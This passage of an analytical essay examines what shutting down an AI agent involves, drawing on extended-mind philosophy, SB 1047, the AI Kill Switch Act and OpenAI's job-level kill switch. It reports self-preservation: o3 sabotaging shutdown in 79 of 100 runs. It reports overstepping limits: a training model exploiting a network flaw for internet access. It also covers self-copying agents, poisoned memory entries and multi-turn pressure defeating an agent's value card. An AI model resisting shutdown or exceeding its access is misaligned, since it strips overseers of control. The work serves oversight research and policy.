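The distance is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution and √(ln 2), or about 0.83, when they have no opening in common. For the first question in the table, Tanner reports a distance of 0.28 between replies with and without the Card. The percentages in the table imply at least 0.55, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

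The Card did not always control the replies. In a preliminary test, Tanner added ten turns to the conversation history, pressuring Ada to flatter and agree. Ada's replies moved 0.62 away from its usual ones, and inserting the Card again in a single turn made no difference. Tanner did not test whether any other one-turn correction would have worked.

The Card also seemed to lose its effect in very long conversations, but Tanner found that the measured drift came from filling them with the same repeated passage. With varied text, the distances between Ada's answers to different questions stayed the same up to 150,000 tokens. This is weak evidence that the Card still worked, because those distances were already at their maximum with or without it and could have stayed there even if it had stopped working.

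### Two files in soul.py

Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, presents a simpler open-source design called soul.py, which uses two files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, values, limits and style, and MEMORY.md is a log of every exchange. The first version put both files into every input in full, which stopped working once the log outgrew the model's input limit. The second version retrieves only relevant memories. The third also has a program that sorts questions by how much of the log they need. "What is my name?" leads to a search for a few entries, while for a request to find patterns across all conversations, the model summarises the whole log in pieces.

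Menon wants agents to survive damage to their files, just as people with severe amnesia keep their skills and emotional responses. An agent has "anchor resilience" of degree *k* if its identity can survive the loss of any *k* − 1 of the files that support it. Menon rates most current agents at degree 1 and soul.py at degree 2, and proposes a design with six files. "Identity" here means consistent behaviour, values and knowledge, since Menon accepts that nothing experiences the time between calls.

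This resilience is useful when a disk fails, but it makes an agent harder to erase. Someone removing an agent of degree 2 would have to delete both files, because either could help reconstruct it. Users can also keep soul.py's files under version control, which saves earlier versions, so deleting the current copies might achieve little.

### The Card as part of a mind

The Card meets the conditions from Otto's case more easily than a search service, a vector database or even the travel agent's memory file. The model never acts without it and never has to look for it. The Card can affect every reply, whereas a note about propeller planes matters only for some flights. The replies usually fit the Card, which is about as much evidence of endorsement as logs can provide, although the ten turns of pressure show that they don't always fit it. The six sample replies come closest to meeting the requirement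 of past endorsement because the model itself produced them, but a value that a person had typed in would not meet it.

Ada's session notes are a weaker case, because the harness selects which ones to retrieve. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish information that is merely stored from active information, which can affect the model's next output. They imagine an agent with two rules, one active only on even-numbered steps and the other only on odd-numbered ones. Someone checking two successive steps would find both rules, but the agent would never choose an action with both active. Similarly, Ada's harness might retrieve a note about a draft paper but miss the note forbidding Ada to send the draft to anyone.

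The comparison with Otto also fails for a more basic reason. Before he opened his notebook, Otto already had tastes, habits and a wish to see the exhibition, and the notebook supplied only an address. Without the Card, only Claude Sonnet remains, not an Ada with a poor memory. If the model is the core, the parity principle makes Ada's values part of Claude Sonnet's mind during the call, and would do the same for the instructions that thousands of other customers send. If the core is the model together with the Card, the Card is already part of the mind before anyone applies the principle. An operator therefore learns less about Ada from the Card's passing the conditions than one might first expect.

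### Stopped, asleep or unplugged

If the operator cuts off Ada's access to Claude Sonnet but leaves the files on the disk, everything in the files is stored and nothing is active, in Perrier and Bennett's terms. The same is true whenever Ada is waiting for a message, because the model keeps no record of the last call and the files do nothing by themselves. A sleeping person is different, because the brain keeps working all night.

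An idle Ada and a stopped Ada can therefore have the same files and the same model. They differ only in what would start the next call. If a timer or an open chat window can still start one, "asleep" is a fair description, since Ada will resume without anyone deciding that it should. If someone would first have to restore its access, "unplugged" is better. Ada is doing nothing in both cases, but neither stop is permanent, because the operator could give the files to another model.

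The extended-mind thesis does not help distinguish an idle Ada from a stopped one, for much the same reason as with shared services. If the files hold Ada's standing beliefs, they do so whether Ada is idle or stopped, and only deleting them would stop everything that belonged to Ada. If only active states count, Ada's mind ends after every reply, and the operator could comply with a stop order by waiting for the current reply to finish.

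It is also unclear whether a second model that read the files would be Ada. Menon treats an agent at two times as continuous if the probabilities of its responses to the same inputs differ by less than some threshold, but does not set that threshold. Tanner's results suggest that the choice of model would matter, since the Card shifted Claude Sonnet's habits much more on some questions than on others, and another model would start with different habits. The answer hardly matters for a stop order, though. If the notes include an unfinished plan to email 300 researchers, a second model could read the plan and send the emails, and the researchers would receive them whether or not the sender was still Ada.

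An operator can avoid these puzzles by separating three things that people might mean by shutting Ada down.

| Aim | What the operator does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Halt activity | Ends the current call, the harness and any programs it started | Files, keys and schedules that could start Ada again |
| Prevent resumption | Cancels schedules, revokes keys and stops other programs from reading the files | Locked files that investigators can examine |
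| Delete memory | Erases the Card, the session notes and all backups | Copies elsewhere, and anything Ada has already done |

Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. Deleting the Card in the middle of a call doesn't halt the call, because the model already has the text. Deletion also may not prevent resumption, because the Card's fixed sentence could survive elsewhere. Tanner's paper prints it in full, and the harness keeps it identical from call to call partly so that its processed form can be cached and reused. A legal duty to stop an agent might require only the first of the three.

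Preventing resumption is usually the hardest to confirm. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, illustrates the problem with a simulated organism that moves around a dish under the control of a tiny program. When the program expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving program takes over the same body, which keeps its position and speed, so ending one program does not stop the movement. Shkolnikov did not test shutdown but argues that agents able to copy themselves would pose the same problem, and recommends keeping credentials, copying and access to new resources under outside control.

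If the operator wants to restart Ada, they first need to check the notes for poisoned entries. Shkolnikov points out that the effects of such entries can outlast the original input. Notes could also carry over a problem by accident. A new session would not include the ten turns of pressure that defeated the Card unless the harness had saved a summary of them.

Whether an agent is halted or deleted may affect whether its model cooperates. Arbel and colleagues discuss tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the models' only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. This is some reason to keep an agent's files when stopping it, although newer models may respond differently.

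### Otto's robot and the scheduled job

A stored goal can also lead to action while the model is off. Gertler raises a similar problem for Clark and Chalmers. Suppose Otto programs a robot with the information in his notebook, and the robot goes with him to the museum and reminds him where he is heading. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the robot contains some of Otto's beliefs. If stored beliefs can cause behaviour without Otto first thinking of them, then the movements they cause in the robot seem to be Otto's behaviour.

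Gertler argues that requiring Otto's behaviour to involve his body goes against the spirit of the claim that nothing is special about skull and skin, and that it would be hard to word such a rule so that it excluded the robot but included an artificial limb. The rule also gives a strange result if the information Otto once programmed into the robot leads it to hit his knee, and his leg shoots out. The kick would count as something he did, because his beliefs and desires caused it and it involved his body.

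A defender of the extended mind could answer that a movement is an action only if beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Any theory of action has to deal with this problem, since a nervous climber's wish to drop a rope might make their hands shake until they drop it by accident. But the answer works better for the knee than for the robot, because if a robot carried out Otto's plan exactly as he intended, its movements would have the right kind of cause.

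Some scheduled jobs only wake the model, while others act without it, and the two kinds match different parts of the example. Shkolnikov mentions OpenHarness, software that runs agents unattended at set times. Such a job is like the robot's reminder, because the stored goal leads to action only after the model has processed it, so cutting off the model prevents the action. The travel agent's nightly script is more like a robot that acts alone, because it can buy a ticket even if no model has run since the day before.

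If stored goals can act directly, the travel agent itself is buying the ticket, and the operator can't truthfully report that it has stopped. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, holds that a mind consists only of current attitudes and experiences. On that view, the agent has no mental states when a scheduled job buys the ticket, and the purchase is an after-effect, like a letter that arrives after its writer has died. The user is charged the same fare either way, and a contract could settle who pays by listing purchases made by scheduled jobs.

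### Whether the self extends

If Otto himself is an extended system, as Clark and Chalmers concluded, then Ada would be the model together with its files, and deleting the files would destroy part of Ada. Harris, however, denies that selves extend.

The argument is about what makes someone the same person over time. Suppose surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients remember the earlier life. The patients are two people, so they can't both be identical to the one earlier person. Many theories of personal identity therefore rule out branching by adding the condition that a later person is the same as an earlier one only if no one else has an equal claim.

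Harris applies this to Otto. Once Otto starts using the notebook, there is both the man, whom Harris calls B-Otto, and the combination of man and notebook, N-Otto. Both continue the earlier Otto's psychology, so N-Otto has a rival and cannot be the earlier Otto. N-Otto always has this rival, because the combination exists only as long as the man does. Harris reaches the same conclusion if identity depends on a continuing life story or on the survival of enough of the brain.

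The argument may prove too much. Harris acknowledges in a footnote that, on the psychological version, B-Otto isn't identical to the earlier Otto either. Otto would then have ceased to exist by starting to use a notebook, which is harder to believe than that he gained a part.

One reply draws on Clark and Chalmers, who thought that denying the extended self would reduce Otto to a bundle of occurrent states and threaten his psychological continuity. One could add that the earlier Otto's true successor is whichever candidate continues him most closely, and that this is N-Otto because it keeps more of his memories. Harris answers that B-Otto still has to remember to carry the notebook and how to use it. B-Otto also shares the earlier Otto's failing memory, while N-Otto has a far better one.

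Gertler accepts the bundle but denies that it destroys continuity. Cars can belong together because one factory made them, although the factory is not a car. In the same way, a series of conscious states could belong to one person because one body produced them. Ada's files are the closest thing to the factory, since Claude Sonnet also produces replies for everyone else.

Harris's conclusion is easier to accept for Ada than for Otto. Claude Sonnet existed before the Card and still serves other customers, so Ada is not Claude Sonnet with extra parts and can readily be described as a combination from the start. But Ada, unlike Otto, can branch. If the operator copied the files and ran them on two models at once, each would have an equal claim to be the earlier Ada. Under a rule that identity cannot survive branching, neither would be the earlier Ada, and an order to stop "Ada" would not cover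 any running process. A sensible order would cover every process that runs from the files or a copy of them.

### Counting agents for liability

Arbel and colleagues treat the problem of copies as a legal one. In their opening story, set in 2030, an agent makes 17 copies of itself to improve someone's home internet connection and brings in models from several companies. Months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can tell which system authorised this, or even how many agents were involved.

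They distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification links each action to a human who can answer for it, much like the rule that banks must know their customers. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems by shared goals, which penalties must take into account to be effective. They illustrate the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does the harm and doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is satisfied whenever either of them succeeds, they will gladly take the blame for each other, and the law has to treat them as one.

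For Ada, thin identification finds the person or firm that runs it. Thick identification is harder because Ada's goals come from the model's training and the user's requests as well as from the Card. Two copies of Ada might count as one agent if each were satisfied when the other finished the work. They would be two agents if each one's goal was to be the one that helped the user. This matters at shutdown because a copy that shares the stopped agent's goal may take over its work. The Card alone would not show which kind of goal the copies had, so an operator would have to watch what one did after the other stopped.

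Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate. The AI systems running it would have reason to share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste the corporation's money. Corporations that chose badly would tend to run out of funds. Coherent agents should therefore emerge without anyone having to decide in advance which models, copies and files belong together.

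The A-corp would outlast any model or file, as a company outlasts its staff, so closing it would not be the same as stopping Ada. Closing it could still help prevent Ada from resuming. If a court suspended the certificate and froze the account, Ada could not sign a contract in the corporation's name or use its money to rent another model. These measures would not stop a scheduled job that already had the user's own card number.

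## California's definition of a full shutdown

Lawmakers can write a shutdown rule without deciding whether Ada has a mind or which files belong to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, did this for the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so it never took effect. Its definition of a "full shutdown" is still specific enough to apply to each part of the travel agent.

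### What a developer had to be able to stop

SB 1047 mainly concerned "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and "covered model derivatives" that the developer controlled.

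The definition was looser in June 2024, when a full shutdown meant ending "any of" these things, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Under a literal reading, a developer that could stop training but not the finished model would have complied. The June wording also applied to "a covered model" without mentioning control, although the committee assured open-source programmers that the duty covered only models that developers themselves controlled. The final text uses "all of" and explicitly includes only models the developer controls.

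The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that, because of that limit, a developer that had published a model's weights did not have to be able to stop other people's copies. If the travel agent ran on such a copy on the user's laptop, the bill would not have required anyone to be able to stop it, because the developer wouldn't control the copy and the bill put no such duty on ordinary users.

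A full shutdown would have stopped the model for every customer. The bill required the developer to consider whether this might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not require a way to stop one customer's agent and leave the others running. A full shutdown also did not involve deleting anything. The June version separately let the state's attorney general ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, but the final version mentions only injunctions and other relief in general terms.

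### A copy combined with other software

The bill's list of derivatives includes unmodified copies, some fine-tuned copies, and any copy "that has been combined with other software". It also includes copies modified in other ways, such as by adding access to tools or data. The travel agent's model qualifies as a derivative in two ways, because the harness is other software and gives the model access to a database and a code tool.

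Whether the harness and the database are parts of the derivative depends on how the phrase is read. On a narrow reading, the derivative is only the copy of the model, and the rest of the phrase describes what someone has done with it. On a broad reading, it is the whole combined product. The narrow reading fits the grammar better. It also fits another clause, which separates the model from the other software by excluding some harms from the bill when a model did not materially contribute to "the other software's ability" to cause them. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to choose between the readings.

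Both readings give the same result for the travel agent, because the user controls the harness and the memory file. If the developer instead sold the agent as a finished service and ran all of it on its own servers, the narrow reading would cover only the model, while the broad one would also cover the harness and perhaps the stored notes. The bill doesn't define "control", and this omission could also have caused arguments when a cloud company hosted a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers.

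The phrase about other software also covers fine-tuned copies that the final text would otherwise exclude. A fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative on its own only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy that a developer fine-tuned for $50,000 would not meet that threshold, but it would count if the developer connected it to an app. The committee's list from June had no minimum cost for fine-tuned copies and did not mention copies combined with other software.

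A separate rule applied to companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to shut down "any resources" the customer was using to train or operate models. This rule could cover more than the definition of a full shutdown. If a developer rented servers from such a company and kept its users' memory files on them, the company might have had to be able to stop the file servers as well.

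### The travel agent under both rules

SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters, such as cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, not unwanted flight bookings. Clark and Chalmers weren't writing about shutdown either, so the table applies both rules outside their intended use. It assumes that the travel agent's model is expensive enough for the bill to cover. For the parity principle, it treats the model as the core and omits the doubtful requirement of past endorsement.

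| Part | Must the developer be able to stop it under SB 1047? | Is it part of the agent's cognition under parity? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes, as the core |
| Harness | No | Unclear, unless the core includes it |
| Memory file | No | Probably |
| Vector database | No | Probably, if the model consults it before most bookings and accepts the results |
| Code tool | No | At most while it runs |
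| Search service | No | At most while it handles a query |
| Nightly script | No | Probably not |

An engineer can fill in the middle column by asking whether each part is a copy of the covered model and whether the developer controls it. Both questions have definite answers that other people can check, which a usable shutdown boundary requires. The answers in the last column depend on logs, experiments and what is chosen as the core.

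The two rules treat the harness differently because the bill defines the core in advance as the model, regardless of what else does the thinking. This makes the bill's rule easy to apply, but a harness that switched to another company's model would keep booking flights after the developer had fully complied.

The disagreement about the code tool and the search service makes little difference, because once the model stops, neither receives new requests from it, although the code tool may still be running a program.

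Both rules leave out the nightly script, the part most likely to spend the user's money that night. SB 1047 excludes it because it isn't a copy of a model.

### The memory file and the rented database

SB 1047's duty to end operation does not cover a text file, even one the developer stores, because a text file does not operate. The parity principle does include the memory file, because the model uses it much as Otto uses his notebook. SB 1047's definition is adequate for halting activity but not for preventing its resumption, since another model could still act on the file. Parity at least draws attention to the file, but it gives no reason to treat the line "rebook whenever the fare drops" differently from the note about propeller planes.

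SB 1047 is more sensible about the vector database. It treats access to data as a modification of the model, so connecting the database changes the model's legal description but leaves the database outside the boundary. The second firm's other customers would keep their service during a full shutdown. Parity could include the database because one agent consults it often, even though the model's developer has no right to switch it off. However, the bill doesn't address the fact that the harness still has the password. Revoking access would fix this without stopping the database.

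Suppose the developer bought the second firm. The model would use the database exactly as before, so the parity result would stay the same. But the developer would now control the database, and on the broad reading might have to be able to stop it. If the model instead stopped consulting the database, the parity result would change but the legal result would not.

Control is a reasonable basis for a legal duty, since it would be unfair to penalise a company for failing to stop something it had no power to stop. But companies can arrange who controls what. A developer might have a subsidiary hold its customers' stored notes, for example. The legislature expected similar tactics over liability, and told courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would frustrate penalties or other relief.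 A shutdown duty based on control might need a similar provision.

### Stop duties after the veto

California now has a different law on advanced models, SB 53. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating the law in connection with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute could become the law's first test.

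In a statement that Congressman Ted Lieu's office published in July 2026, a supporter of a federal shutdown bill said that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut a system down. Supporters of a bill have an interest in stressing the gap it would fill, and the statement presumably refers to American law. In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it and bring it to a halt in a "safe state". The Act doesn't define that phrase. This could help with the nightly script, since an agent that is still buying tickets is hardly in a safe state, but companies would have to guess what else the phrase required.

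The federal bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million a year from them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would have to carry out the order itself, and the government would have no switch of its own. A company that did not carry out the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

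The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference (running a model to produce output), end users' access, suspend a single account, and "shut down" the technology. Suspending a single account suits the travel agent far better than SB 1047's shutdown for all users. The bill does not define "shut down", but the term presumably means more than stopping inference, which is listed separately. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software and tools that use AI to operate autonomously, so the travel agent's harness might be included if a large company sold the agent as an online service. The responsible agency would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could settle what shutting down includes.

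After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation. The House bill does not mention memory stores. For an agent like Ada, saving the weights alone would preserve very little. The bill also suggests moving work that depends on a dangerous system to a backup or an earlier version. If a poisoned note caused the problem, the earlier version might read the same note and cause the same problem.

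### Stopping a job and the work it started

Some companies already stop models at a finer scale than SB 1047 required. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the model output of any job on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, the job requests an identification number from Control Room.
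2. The job sends this number with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system has Control Room mark the number as terminated, and the engine refuses all further requests that carry it.

The delay comes from the engines storing recent permissions briefly to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse everything. OpenAI put the control in the engines because researchers write and change the jobs' code too often for a safety measure to depend on it.

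The boundary here is a job number. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a refusal applies to every model used under the same number, so switching to another model in the same system, as the travel agent's harness might, would not get around it. However, the research program around the model may keep running, and a nightly script would too.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers this halt to a job's model output, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same report describes a much broader stop. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model in training exploited a flaw in the company's network settings on 20 September and gained limited internet access. This was still narrower than SB 1047's full shutdown, which would also have included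 models already in use.

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Qinghua Lu would also include delegated work and saved instructions in a shutdown. Lu's coordinated shutdown depends on records of every task an agent starts or delegates and the permissions it uses. The agents cannot alter these records. When a stop begins, a controller uses the records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. A separate verifier then checks for anything still running or able to restart. Before testing resumes, people review any stored information that the agents will use again.

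For the travel agent, this method would catch the nightly script and the line in the memory file without anyone asking whether they belonged to its mind. Lu notes that checking whether a process is still running can be easier than understanding the task it performs. But the method depends heavily on complete records. If some are missing, the controller may also have to stop unrelated work. Even with complete records, it cannot stop anything outside the evaluator's control. Lu designed the method for test environments, where one organisation controls most of the parts. A user with a laptop, a rented database and an airline booking would have less control.

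### Adding memory to the definition

Legislators could use the parity principle to improve a bill like SB 1047, which covered every copy of a model but not the notes that another model might read. They could add a duty to review an agent's memory stores before anyone restarts it, but specifying which stores to review would be difficult.

A clause based on the parity conditions might cover "any store that the system regularly consults and whose contents it accepts". The parties could argue about whether consulting a store before 60% of bookings counted as regular, and whether "the system" meant the model or the harness. A company could also escape the clause by prompting its model to treat the store's contents as doubtful. A clause covering every store the agent had permission to read or change in the past 90 days would avoid these disputes, because an engineer could compile the list from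 account settings and access records.

That list might be very long. If the travel agent could open 10,000 company documents, reviewers could reasonably use the reliability condition to start with the files the agent consults most. But they should still review the rest, because an instruction that applies only when a fare drops could be in a file that the model rarely reads.

The duty would also have to fall on someone other than the developer, who can't inspect a user's laptop and probably shouldn't be able to. SB 1047 placed its shutdown duties on developers and companies that run computing clusters, so a memory clause would have extended the law to thousands of businesses and individuals. A less burdensome option would be to use the notice in the House bill, which requires a company, where practicable, to tell operators and users about a shutdown order. The company could also use the notice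 to tell them to cancel scheduled jobs and check their memory files before connecting another model.
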